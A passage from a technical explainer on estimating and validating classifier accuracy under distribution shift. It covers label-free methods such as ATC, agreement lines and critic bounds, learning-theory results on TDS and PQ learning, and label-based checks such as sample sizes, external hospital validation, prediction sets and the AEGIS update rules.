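Garg and colleagues tested ATC on real and artificial shifts. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy, using the entropy score and probabilities calibrated on source data. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's classes into broader ones. "New kinds" means the target contains subclasses, such as a breed of dog, that were absent from training.

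| Target | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC is better in every row, but its errors are largest when the target domain contains something new, which is when a developer most needs a reliable estimate.

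### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another approach compares the predictions of several models. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) considers networks trained by the same procedure with different random choices. It proves that the average disagreement between two such networks equals their average error if the ensemble, meaning the combined vote of all possible runs, is calibrated.

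To see why, suppose there are two classes, and take all the inputs for which 90% of runs predict "dog". Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 90% of these inputs are dogs, so a random run is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 18%. But if only 60% are dogs, the error is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%, while the disagreement is still 18%.

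Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when a developer would want to use the method. Checking calibration on new data requires labels. In tests by Garg and colleagues, accuracy estimates based on the disagreement between two runs were off by an average of 17.9 points on Amazon reviews and 24.4 points on shifted digit images.

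Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used agreement in a way that doesn't require calibration. For many pairs of neural networks, often with different designs, they plotted each pair's agreement on the target against its agreement on the source, using probit axes. Where the accuracy line of Miller and colleagues holds, the agreement points also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the agreement line without target labels and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

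On the rebuilt ImageNet, for example, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A source accuracy of 76% has a probit of 0.706, which the line converts to 0.412, or a predicted accuracy of 66%. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, gives 64%. Baek and colleagues report average errors of about two percentage points or less on datasets where the agreement line holds.

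Unlike ATC, their method can also show when its estimate may be unreliable. On Camelyon17, the tissue dataset on which source accuracy is a poor predictor of target accuracy, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the figures were 0.74 and 0.42. A developer can plot agreement without labelling anything, and has reason to distrust the estimate if the points are scattered.

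The warning can fail. The match between the two lines is an empirical pattern that Baek and colleagues found only for neural networks. On CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set, both lines fitted the data almost perfectly, but their slopes differed by more than chance would explain (0.84 for agreement, 0.77 for accuracy). And if the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same, every pair of networks agrees as often as before, so agreement cannot reveal the change.

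### What a wrong estimate does to calibration

Bahi (2026) found that confidence and agreement fail together in a test on graphs, reported in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as products or users of a website, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours.

Bahi wanted to recalibrate such networks without target labels. He showed for a simple model that if the shift affects all items alike, adjusting one number, the temperature, is enough to restore calibration. The temperature divides all the network's scores before they become probabilities, so a higher temperature lowers the network's confidence. The right temperature makes average confidence match accuracy on the target domain. Without labels to measure that accuracy, Bahi estimated it twice, once with ATC and once from agreement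 between predictions on slightly altered copies of the graph, and used the lower estimate.

On simulated graphs with altered features, this reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.203 to 0.100. On five real graphs with added noise in the features, it increased the error every time:

| Graph | No recalibration | Label-free temperature | Temperature set with target labels |
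|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

On amazon-ratings, the estimated accuracy was 0.81 and the true accuracy was 0.38. Raising the average confidence to 0.81 therefore left it 0.43 too high, which accounts for the whole calibration error. Bahi used the lower of the two estimates, so both must have been at least 0.81, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. The last column shows that using a single temperature didn't cause this error. Bahi suggests that links make estimation harder because a shift in one item's features also affects its neighbours, and because how strongly similar items tend to be linked can change too.

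### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy in all cases, even with unlimited data. If the classifier can be any function, its target accuracy can be identified only if the assumptions, the source distribution and the target inputs together determine the target's label probabilities.

To see why, suppose a method could give the correct target accuracy of every classifier. Take two classifiers that differ only on one small group of inputs, where the first answers "positive" and the second "negative". We can calculate from the difference between their accuracies how many inputs in that group are positive. Repeating this for every group would recover all the label probabilities, so estimating accuracy in general is as hard as finding the best classifier for the target.

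Assuming either covariate shift or label shift is enough to determine accuracy in the target domain, but the two assumptions can give different answers for the same data. Take the earlier test with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and suppose its result is the only input. Half of the source cases are positive, and the share of positive results falls from 55% in the source to 19% in the target. Under label shift, 5% of target cases are positive and accuracy is 85.5%, as before. Under covariate shift, positive results are right 86.4% of the time and negative results 94.4%, as in the source, so accuracy is 92.9%. A method that always gives the correct accuracy under one assumption will therefore give the wrong accuracy here if the other assumption holds.

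The error can be much larger. In the two-feature example, where accuracy could be 30% or 95%, any estimate computed from the unlabelled data is off by at least 32.5 percentage points in one of the two cases.

### Bounding the error with a critic

For many uses, a figure that the error probably won't exceed is more valuable than a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive such a bound and state the assumption it needs. For two classifiers h and h′, the disagreement discrepancy is how much more often they disagree on the target than on the source:

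$$\Delta(h,h') = \varepsilon_T(h,h') - \varepsilon_S(h,h').$$

If y\* is the true labelling rule, disagreement with y\* is simply error, so

$$\varepsilon_T(h) = \varepsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*).$$

The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y\* with a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. With n_S labelled source inputs and n_T target inputs, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

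$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

where the hats mark values measured on samples. Suppose h has 8% source error, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. The first two terms add up to 30%. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and 99% confidence, the last term adds 3.4 points. With only 68 target inputs, as in some of their tests, it would add about 19.

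The HΔH bound has to allow for the worst pair of classifiers in the class, while this one fixes h and searches only for its critic. It also replaces the λ term with the assumption about the critic, though neither can be checked without target labels. The justification for the assumption is that the critic was chosen to disagree with h on the target domain, and the true rule wasn't. The critic is a linear function of the network's features or of its class scores, and earlier experiments suggest that such functions can be accurate even under large shifts.

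Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 collections of images. The last column below shows how often the true error was no higher than the predicted one, for models trained without a domain discriminator:

| Method | Average gap from true error | True error within prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
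| Critic on all features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic on class scores, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% |

An estimator that overestimated and underestimated accuracy equally often would have about 50% in the last column. ATC has 30%, so it usually overestimated accuracy, and those overestimates averaged 8.4 points. The critic on class scores almost never overestimated accuracy, but its predictions were on average more than twice as far from the true accuracy as ATC's.

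For models trained with DANN or CDAN, the error bound from the critic on class scores held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this because a critic with discrepancy Δ can also serve as a domain discriminator with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, and these methods train the features so that discriminators can't tell the domains apart. A critic that uses such features may therefore have a small discrepancy even if the classifier is wrong on much of the target.

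### The flaw in the critic's training

The bound is only as good as the critic, and Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in how Rosenfeld and Garg train it. Disagreement is a yes-or-no quantity, so training needs a smooth substitute. Theirs compares the critic's score s_y for the class that h predicts with the average of its scores for the other K − 1 classes:

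$$\ell = \log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(s_y - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\textstyle\sum_{c\neq y}s_c\big)\Big).$$

But the critic disagrees with h as soon as a single other class scores higher than h's class. Suppose there are ten classes, and the critic gives h's class a score of 2, another class 3 and the rest 0. The critic disagrees with h, yet the loss is 1.84, compared with 0.69 if all ten scores were equal.

This can cause errors even when the critic is perfectly trained. To maximise the discrepancy, the critic should disagree on every kind of input that is more common in the target than in the source. Marchant and colleagues prove that with more than two classes, the loss can be lower when the critic agrees on some of these inputs. With ten classes, this happens when an input is between 56% and 100% as common in the source as in the target. The critic then misses part of the maximum discrepancy, so the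 bound may be too low. This problem does not occur with two classes.

Their corrected loss is −log(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability the critic gives to h's class, so it doesn't depend on how the critic divides the remaining probability. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With either loss, though, the true error exceeded the bound more often than guaranteed when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but their check left out domain-adversarial models, which may explain the difference. The new loss improves the search for a critic but doesn't ensure that the assumption about the true labels holds.

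Critics can also help distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The Detectron test trains a critic to fit the source labels while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the target sample. It raises an alarm if the critic disagrees more than it could on a fresh source sample. Marchant and colleagues applied it to heart-disease records with five levels of severity. Correcting a similar flaw in Detectron's original loss raised the AUROC for recognising a shifted sample from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten target patients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20. An alarm means that a classifier can fit the source data and still give different answers on these patients, but it doesn't prove that the deployed classifier's answers are wrong.

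### Accepting or rejecting a new domain

A developer who wants a guarantee before using the classifier could compute a distance between the domains, such as the discrepancy, and use the classifier only if that distance is small. Unlabelled samples of reasonable size contain enough information for this, but the computation can be impractical. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that computing discrepancy-based distances takes exponential time in general, even for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a single linear boundary.

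Theorists have therefore studied learners that may refuse to answer. In both of the main models, the learner receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs, and the same unknown rule f from a known class labels the inputs in both domains.

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner accepts or rejects the whole target set. With high probability:

- If it accepts, it returns a classifier h whose target error, Pr_T[h(x) ≠ f(x)], is at most ε.
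- If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

In PQ learning, the learner returns a classifier h and a selector g that accepts or rejects each input separately. With high probability:

- At most a fraction ε of target inputs are both accepted by g and misclassified by h.
- The selector rejects at most a fraction ε of *source* inputs.

Neither model guarantees that the classifier will be usable in a new domain. A TDS learner may reject any target domain that differs from the source, including one on which its classifier would be perfect. A PQ learner may reject every target input. Its error limit, ε, is a share of all target inputs, so if ε is 5% and the selector accepts only 10% of target inputs, half of the accepted predictions could be wrong.

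Cut-off classifiers show how such a guarantee is possible. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, inputs below some unknown cut-off are positive, and the training labels are positive up to 0.49 and negative from 0.51. The cut-off must lie between these two values. A PQ learner can reject inputs in that gap, about 2% of the source, and classify everything else without error. A TDS learner can accept the target set if few enough of its inputs fall in the gap. A target input of 5 is also safe to classify, although it is far outside the source range, because every cut-off that fits the training labels makes it negative.

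This certainty comes entirely from the assumption that one rule labels both domains. Neither TDS nor PQ learning can detect concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged. If a new hospital uses a cut-off of 0.7 and its inputs are distributed exactly as before, a TDS learner accepts with high probability and a PQ learner accepts about 98% of the inputs, but the classifier is wrong on the 20% of inputs between 0.5 and 0.7.

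### Why the two models are equally hard

A developer can use a PQ learner, which rejects individual inputs, to judge a whole dataset by counting how many target inputs it rejects and turning down the set if there are too many. Rejecting whole datasets, as a TDS learner does, looks like an easier task, but in May 2026 Klivans and colleagues proved that an efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into an efficient PQ learner.

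The proof starts by running the TDS learner. If it accepts, the selector can accept every input. If it rejects, its decision must depend on the difference between the domains, because it would almost always accept a fresh set of source inputs. Suppose it accepts 99% of the time when given 1,000 source inputs as the test set and 49% of the time when given 1,000 target inputs. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs one at a time lowers the acceptance rate by 50 points over 1,000 replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.05 points or more. Fixing the other 999 inputs at suitable values turns the learner into a very weak test of whether a single input came from the source or the target.

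The algorithm uses many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions, running the TDS learner again within each one. It stops dividing when a region falls into one of these categories:

- The TDS learner accepts on the region, and its classifier is reliable there.
- The region contains almost only target inputs. The selector rejects it, which costs few source inputs.
- The region contains almost only source inputs. The selector accepts it with any label, since few target inputs are affected.

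Ordinary boosting, the standard way to combine weak tests, reweights the inputs. The TDS learner might then accept a reweighted target, but its classifier could still have a high error on the original target. Dividing the inputs into separate regions avoids this problem.

Because of the equivalence, hardness results for PQ learning now apply to TDS learning. For halfspaces, TDS learning with error ε is at least as hard as learning the intersection of a number of halfspaces proportional to 1/ε. The authors describe even the case of two halfspaces as a long-standing open question. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, learning the intersection of a large number of halfspaces requires sub-exponential time. A wide margin between the classes doesn't remove the difficulty. So probably no efficient method can certify linear classifiers, which are among the simplest in use, on arbitrary data.

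Efficient TDS learners exist if the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal one. Klivans and colleagues offer an alternative that lets the learner query the label of any input before it sees the target. The learner can then estimate the boundary accurately and reject only inputs too close to it. This procedure runs in polynomial time and requires no assumptions about either input distribution. Querying arbitrary inputs is reasonable when a formula or a simulation supplies the labels, but a radiologist would struggle to label an arbitrary array of pixels.

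### Multiaccuracy as a benchmark

The guarantees above also assume that some classifier in the class is always right, which is rarely true of real data. Without that assumption, the usual TDS guarantee limits the target error to λ + opt + ε, where λ is the lowest total error of one classifier on both domains and opt is the lowest source error in the class. This guarantee is weak even when the two domains are identical. If the best classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs in each domain, λ is 20% and opt is 10%, so the guarantee allows an error of about 30%, compared with about 10% under ordinary learning theory.

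Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a stricter standard in November 2026. The shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h is

$$\text{SMAE}(h) = \sup_{f\in H}\big(\Pr\nolimits_T[h(x)\neq f(x)] - \varepsilon_S(f)\big).$$

This quantity is small if h disagrees with each classifier f on the target no more often than f is wrong on the source. When the domains are identical, the true labels meet this standard exactly, because they disagree with f precisely when f is wrong. Its definition uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, so a learner can try to minimise the quantity directly.

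The link to target error takes two steps. If h\* is the classifier that achieves λ, then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \Pr\nolimits_T[h(x)\neq h^*(x)] + \varepsilon_T(h^*) \le \text{SMAE}(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*) = \text{SMAE}(h) + \lambda.$$

A learner that reduces the SMAE to ε therefore has a target error of at most λ + ε, without the extra opt term. In the example with 10% errors, this lowers the limit from about 30% to about 20%. When there is no shift, an efficient conversion from earlier work can achieve the usual 10%.

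That conversion also means the new task is at least as hard as ordinary learning with imperfect labels. Stavropoulos shows that for halfspaces in d dimensions and normally distributed training inputs, the computation required grows at least as fast as d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. This bound applies to algorithms that work from estimated averages, including gradient descent.

The bound still contains λ, which nobody can estimate without target labels. The learner also still has to accept whenever the inputs match, even if the correct labels have changed.

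## Checking a new domain with labels

Every estimate of accuracy made without labels depends on an assumption about how the domains are related. A developer who labels a random sample of target inputs does not need such an assumption, because they can use the sample to estimate target accuracy directly, whatever kind of shift has occurred. They still have to decide which domains to test, how many inputs to label, and which of the four meanings of consistency to check.

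### Hospitals that supplied no training data

In external validation, researchers test a finished classifier on data from a place that contributed nothing to its development. A developer who already has data from several places can imitate this with leave-one-domain-out testing, which involves training on all the domains except one, testing on that one, and repeating the process for each domain.

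Pooling the data and holding out a random tenth of the patients is easier. This gives a fair estimate for new patients from the same hospitals, but it hides differences between hospitals because every hospital in the test set is also in the training set. A classifier that uses those differences, such as unequal rates of disease, also scores higher on the test. This is largely why the pneumonia network built by Zech's team reached a pooled AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

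In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated each model on two hospitals, then tested it on a third without any adjustment, leaving out each hospital in turn. According to the news site Libnanews, their data covered 35,702 hospital stays by adults who had general anaesthesia at three Japanese hospitals. In 10.9% of the stays, the patient had a complication such as an infection, an unplanned second operation or death. One model had an AUROC of 0.791 using only information available before surgery, and 0.817 with data from the operation and the start of follow-up. The higher figure doesn't apply when deciding whether to operate, because the extra data don't exist yet. All three hospitals belong to one university's network, so results could still be quite different at a community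 hospital or in another country.

An average over domains should come with the worst domain's result. An average AUROC of 0.817 could come from 0.82, 0.82 and 0.81 at three hospitals, or from 0.88, 0.87 and 0.70. But the lowest of many results will be low partly by chance. If a classifier is 88% accurate at each of 20 hospitals and each hospital labels 200 cases, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 84%. Each domain's result therefore needs its own margin of error, and the worst hospital needs a second sample before anyone concludes that something is wrong there.

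The number of hospitals also limits what such a test can establish, however many patients each one has. If a classifier would fail at 63% of all hospitals, three chosen at random would still all pass 5% of the time. Fourteen would all pass 5% of the time if the failure rate were 19%. *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026) used data from 14 institutions, covering 508,097 hospital encounters. Its models predicted complications about as well as earlier models from a single centre. This is encouraging evidence that the approach works on varied data, but only results for institutions left out of training would show how well it is likely to work at a fifteenth.

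### What 200 labels can show

Suppose a classifier has 91% accuracy in the source domain, measured on so many cases that the sampling error is negligible. The developer labels 200 random target cases, and the classifier is right on 176 of them, or 88%. The 95% interval for target accuracy is

$$0.88 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{200}} = 0.88 \pm 0.045,$$

or about 83.5% to 92.5%. Since this contains 91%, a standard test finds no significant difference between the domains.

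Reporting this as consistent accuracy would be a mistake, because the interval also contains 84%, a loss of seven points. A difference test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed and rejects it only if there is enough evidence against it, so a developer who labels very few cases will almost always "pass".

Non-inferiority and equivalence tests put the burden of proof on the other side. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest change that would be acceptable, and then has to show that the real change is smaller:

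- A non-inferiority test shows that target accuracy is not worse than source accuracy by more than the margin. The developer computes an interval for target accuracy minus source accuracy, and its lower end must be above minus the margin.
- An equivalence test also rules out a large improvement, so the whole interval must lie between minus the margin and plus the margin.

At the usual 5% level, these tests use a 90% interval because each allows a 5% chance of error at either end. In the example, the 90% interval for target accuracy is 84.2% to 91.8%. With a margin of five points, the lower end would have to be above 86%, so the classifier fails the non-inferiority test too. Two hundred labels are too few to show either that accuracy has changed or that it has stayed within five points.

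How many would be enough depends mainly on how close the true accuracy p is to the limit of 86%. For an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, the developer needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.86)^2}.$$

| True target accuracy | Target labels needed |
|---|---|
| 91% | 200 |
| 90% | 350 |
| 89% | 670 |
| 88% | 1,630 |
| 87% | 7,000 |

If accuracy is unchanged, 200 labels are usually enough, and about 280 are enough for the equivalence test. A real loss of three points is within the margin, but confirming this takes eight times as many labels. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number in the first row. The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to pass.

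These numbers are calculated as if source accuracy were known exactly. If the developer measured it on only 200 cases as well, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of three.

Overall accuracy is also the easiest quantity to measure. If 5% of target cases are positive, a random sample of 200 includes about ten positives. If a classifier detects nine of ten, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%.

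### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

Checking calibration takes especially large numbers of labelled cases when the outcome is rare. In 2019, a team in New Zealand tested the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, a British score that estimates a patient's risk of dying after non-cardiac surgery. Libnanews reports that on 360,140 New Zealand patients the score had an AUROC of 0.906 but was poorly calibrated. The score is an ordinary statistical formula, so poor calibration in a new domain isn't limited to machine learning.

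A sample of 200 patients would probably have missed such a problem. Suppose a score predicts an average risk of 2% in a country where the true risk is 1%. Among 200 patients, it predicts four deaths and about two occur, but two or fewer would occur 24% of the time even if the score were right. Among 10,000 patients, it predicts 200 deaths and about 100 occur, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The precision of the check depends on the number of deaths, so rarer outcomes require more patients.

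Matching the overall death rate isn't enough either, because a score can overestimate the risk of healthy patients and underestimate that of frail ones. To detect this, the developer has to compare predicted and observed deaths within each band of risk, which leaves fewer deaths for each comparison. If the score is too high by the same factor everywhere, the developer can simply subtract a constant from each patient's log-odds. Subtracting 0.7, for example, roughly halves small risks and doesn't change the ranking.

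### Whether individual predictions hold

Accuracy can stay the same while many predictions change, so individual predictions need a separate test. The test uses pairs of inputs that should get the same answer, such as one patient's scans from an old and a new machine, or a photograph and a slightly darker copy. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the classifier gives different answers.

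Counting flips requires no labels, and it can give a lower bound on the error rate. When the two copies have the same correct label, at least one answer in every flipped pair is wrong, so a flip rate of 12% means the error rate, averaged over the two copies, is at least 6%. A low flip rate doesn't imply a low error rate, because a classifier that classifies every patient as healthy never flips.

If the developer does have labels, pairs also reduce the number of patients needed to measure a change in accuracy. Suppose 200 patients are scanned on both machines, and the classifier is right on only the old scan for ten patients and on only the new scan for four. Accuracy has fallen by three percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 3.6 points. With 200 different patients on each machine and similar accuracies, the margin would be about six points, because some of the difference would come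 from one group being harder to diagnose.

Altered copies are useful only if the correct answer stays the same. Darkening a chest X-ray may hide a faint shadow, and swapping a word in a review may reverse its meaning. *CARETS* (2022), a set of consistency tests for models that answer questions about images, had people check its generated questions. For each question type, it sampled 100 pairs and collected five answers to every question from Mechanical Turk workers, who could also mark a question as ambiguous. A question counted as a human error if most workers chose "ambiguous" or no answer got a majority. Low human accuracy points to a bad test, which a developer should fix before attributing errors to the model.

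Large language models bring a further complication, since they can give different answers to exactly the same question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured both kinds of inconsistency in November 2026. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The researchers gave them to 18 models and scored each model in several ways:

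| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Share of prompts answered correctly on one try | 96% to 98% |
| Share of families solved when one success in four was enough | 100% |
| Share of families solved consistently across repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best models could solve a version of every task, but on about one family in seven they didn't do so reliably. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between the last two measures was 80 points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

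Part of the drop from 97% to 86% is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 16 in a row only 61%. The stricter score is still the relevant one for someone who will run the same task thousands of times without checking the answers. But it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong in four attempts.

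### Labels for prediction sets

A classifier that is unsure can return several possible classes instead of one. Doctors could then rule out whatever is missing from the list, provided the list nearly always contains the truth. The usual way to build such prediction sets is as follows:

1. Give every class c a score for each input x, which is low when the class fits. One minus the predicted probability will do.
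2. Take labelled examples whose true class is c, and find the threshold that 90% of their scores for c don't exceed.
3. For a new input, return every class whose score is at or below its threshold.

If new inputs resemble the labelled examples, the prediction set will include the true class for about 90% of the inputs in each class, a share called the coverage. Many developers instead use one threshold for all classes, which guarantees 90% coverage only on average over all inputs.

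Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, tested how well thresholds from the source domain hold up in a new one. Each cell below gives the result with one shared threshold, then with a separate threshold for each class:

| Shift | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
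| Clip art to photographs, 65 classes | 98.1%, 97.4% | 19.2%, 86.4% | 1.6, 3.3 |
| Clean to damaged images, 100 classes | 83.8%, 82.4% | 38.7%, 66.9% | 2.6, 3.6 |
| Sketches to photographs, 345 classes | 97.2%, 94.5% | 45.6%, 61.7% | 4.9, 13.9 |
| Human actions, new sensor, 5 classes | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0%, 0.1% | 0.7, 0.8 |

In the first row, average coverage was well above the 90% target, but for one class the prediction sets omitted the correct label four times out of five. Using separate thresholds mostly fixed this problem, though it didn't help on the action videos. On the sketches, it raised coverage for the worst class but lowered average coverage among the worst tenth of classes from 87% to 78%.

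Han and colleagues prove that source labels and unlabelled target inputs can't determine the right thresholds in general. A rule without target labels can always be safe by returning every class, but any such rule that covers every class in all the target domains consistent with its data must return unnecessarily large sets in some of them. The developer therefore needs target labels for each class. The most cautious finite threshold for a class is the highest score among its m labelled examples. This is too low only if all m come from the 90% of the class with the lowest scores, which has probability 0.9^m. For 95% confidence across 60 classes, the method allows each class a failure probability of 0.05/(2 × 60), or about 0.0004. This requires at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total.

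With fewer than 74 labeled examples of a class, the method includes that class in every set, which is safe but useless. Just above 74, the sets are still large. On a collection of action videos with 60 classes, sets built with 79 labels per class were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary target thresholds, which lack the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.3 times as large. Getting every threshold within ε of its ideal value requires a number of labels per class proportional to (log K)/ε², where K is the number of classes. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels, while adding classes raises the number per class only slowly.

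Thresholds set from only a few target labels can perform worse than thresholds carried over from the source. In the same experiment, ordinary thresholds based on 19 target labels per class covered the worst tenth of classes 75.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the source thresholds. The target thresholds became better than the source thresholds at about 42 labels per class.

All these figures are for a developer who can collect the same number of labels for every class. With 345 classes, the minimum of 91 labels per class comes to 31,395 labels. In a simulation where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labelling that many randomly chosen inputs left 59% of the classes without a usable threshold.

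### Re-testing after an update

A test result applies to one version of a classifier at one time. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes that medical developers repeat validation and fine-tuning locally instead of relying on a single external test followed by surveillance, and accepts that this may cost more. Developers then have to decide after each update whether to release the new version, and after each new batch of data whether the old version is still safe.

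Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turn these decisions into fixed rules. They posted the work in March 2026, and Newsbeast reports that the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published it on 13 October. The developer keeps a "golden" test set that no version ever trains on. After each retraining, AEGIS checks the new version in this order and stops at the first rule that applies:

1. Reject it if performance on the golden set is below a safety floor.
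2. Send it for clinical review if it is only just above the floor, or has fallen too far below the first approved version.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if the inputs have shifted moderately, or if there are concerns about fairness or explainability.
4. Otherwise approve it.

AEGIS raises a separate alarm about the version already in use if that version falls below the safety floor on the newest batch, does clearly worse there than on the golden set, or receives inputs that have shifted drastically. This alarm is independent of the decision on a new version, so AEGIS can reject the new version and raise an alarm about the old one, leaving a hospital with no version it can trust.

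Afdideh and colleagues tried the rules on a classifier that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in intensive-care records. Over 11 rounds, the system produced every type of decision and two alarms. The researchers had designed several batches to trigger particular decisions, for example by reversing most of the positive labels. The run therefore tests whether the rules can operate, but it gives little evidence of how often they would be right in a hospital.

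One decision in the March version also seems to break the rules. The first approved version had a sensitivity of 72.3%, and a fall of more than 1.5 points from that was supposed to trigger clinical review. A fall to 70.2% triggered a review in one round, but in the next round AEGIS approved a new version with a sensitivity of 69.7%.

The 1.5-point limit is very small for the amount of data. Afdideh and colleagues compare point estimates directly because the golden set has 4,067 patients, and they recommend interval-based non-inferiority tests when there are fewer than about 500 cases. But sensitivity depends only on the patients with sepsis. If sepsis is as common as in the initial training data, the golden set has about 360 such patients, so by their own advice the sepsis test should have used intervals. With that many patients, the 95% margin on a sensitivity of 72% is nearly five points.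 Testing both versions on the same patients removes some of this noise, but probably not enough for a 1.5-point limit.

Their other trial shows more clearly why a fixed test set is useful. A network outlined brain tumours on scans taken after treatment, and the score measured how well its outlines overlapped with those of experts. The researchers then began adding scans taken before surgery to the training data. Over the next few rounds, the score on newly arriving scans rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while the score on the golden set, which contained only post-treatment scans, fell from 0.742 to about 0.70. A developer who looked only at the newest data would have seen steady improvement, but AEGIS rejected all five later versions because they did worse on the golden set than the last released one.
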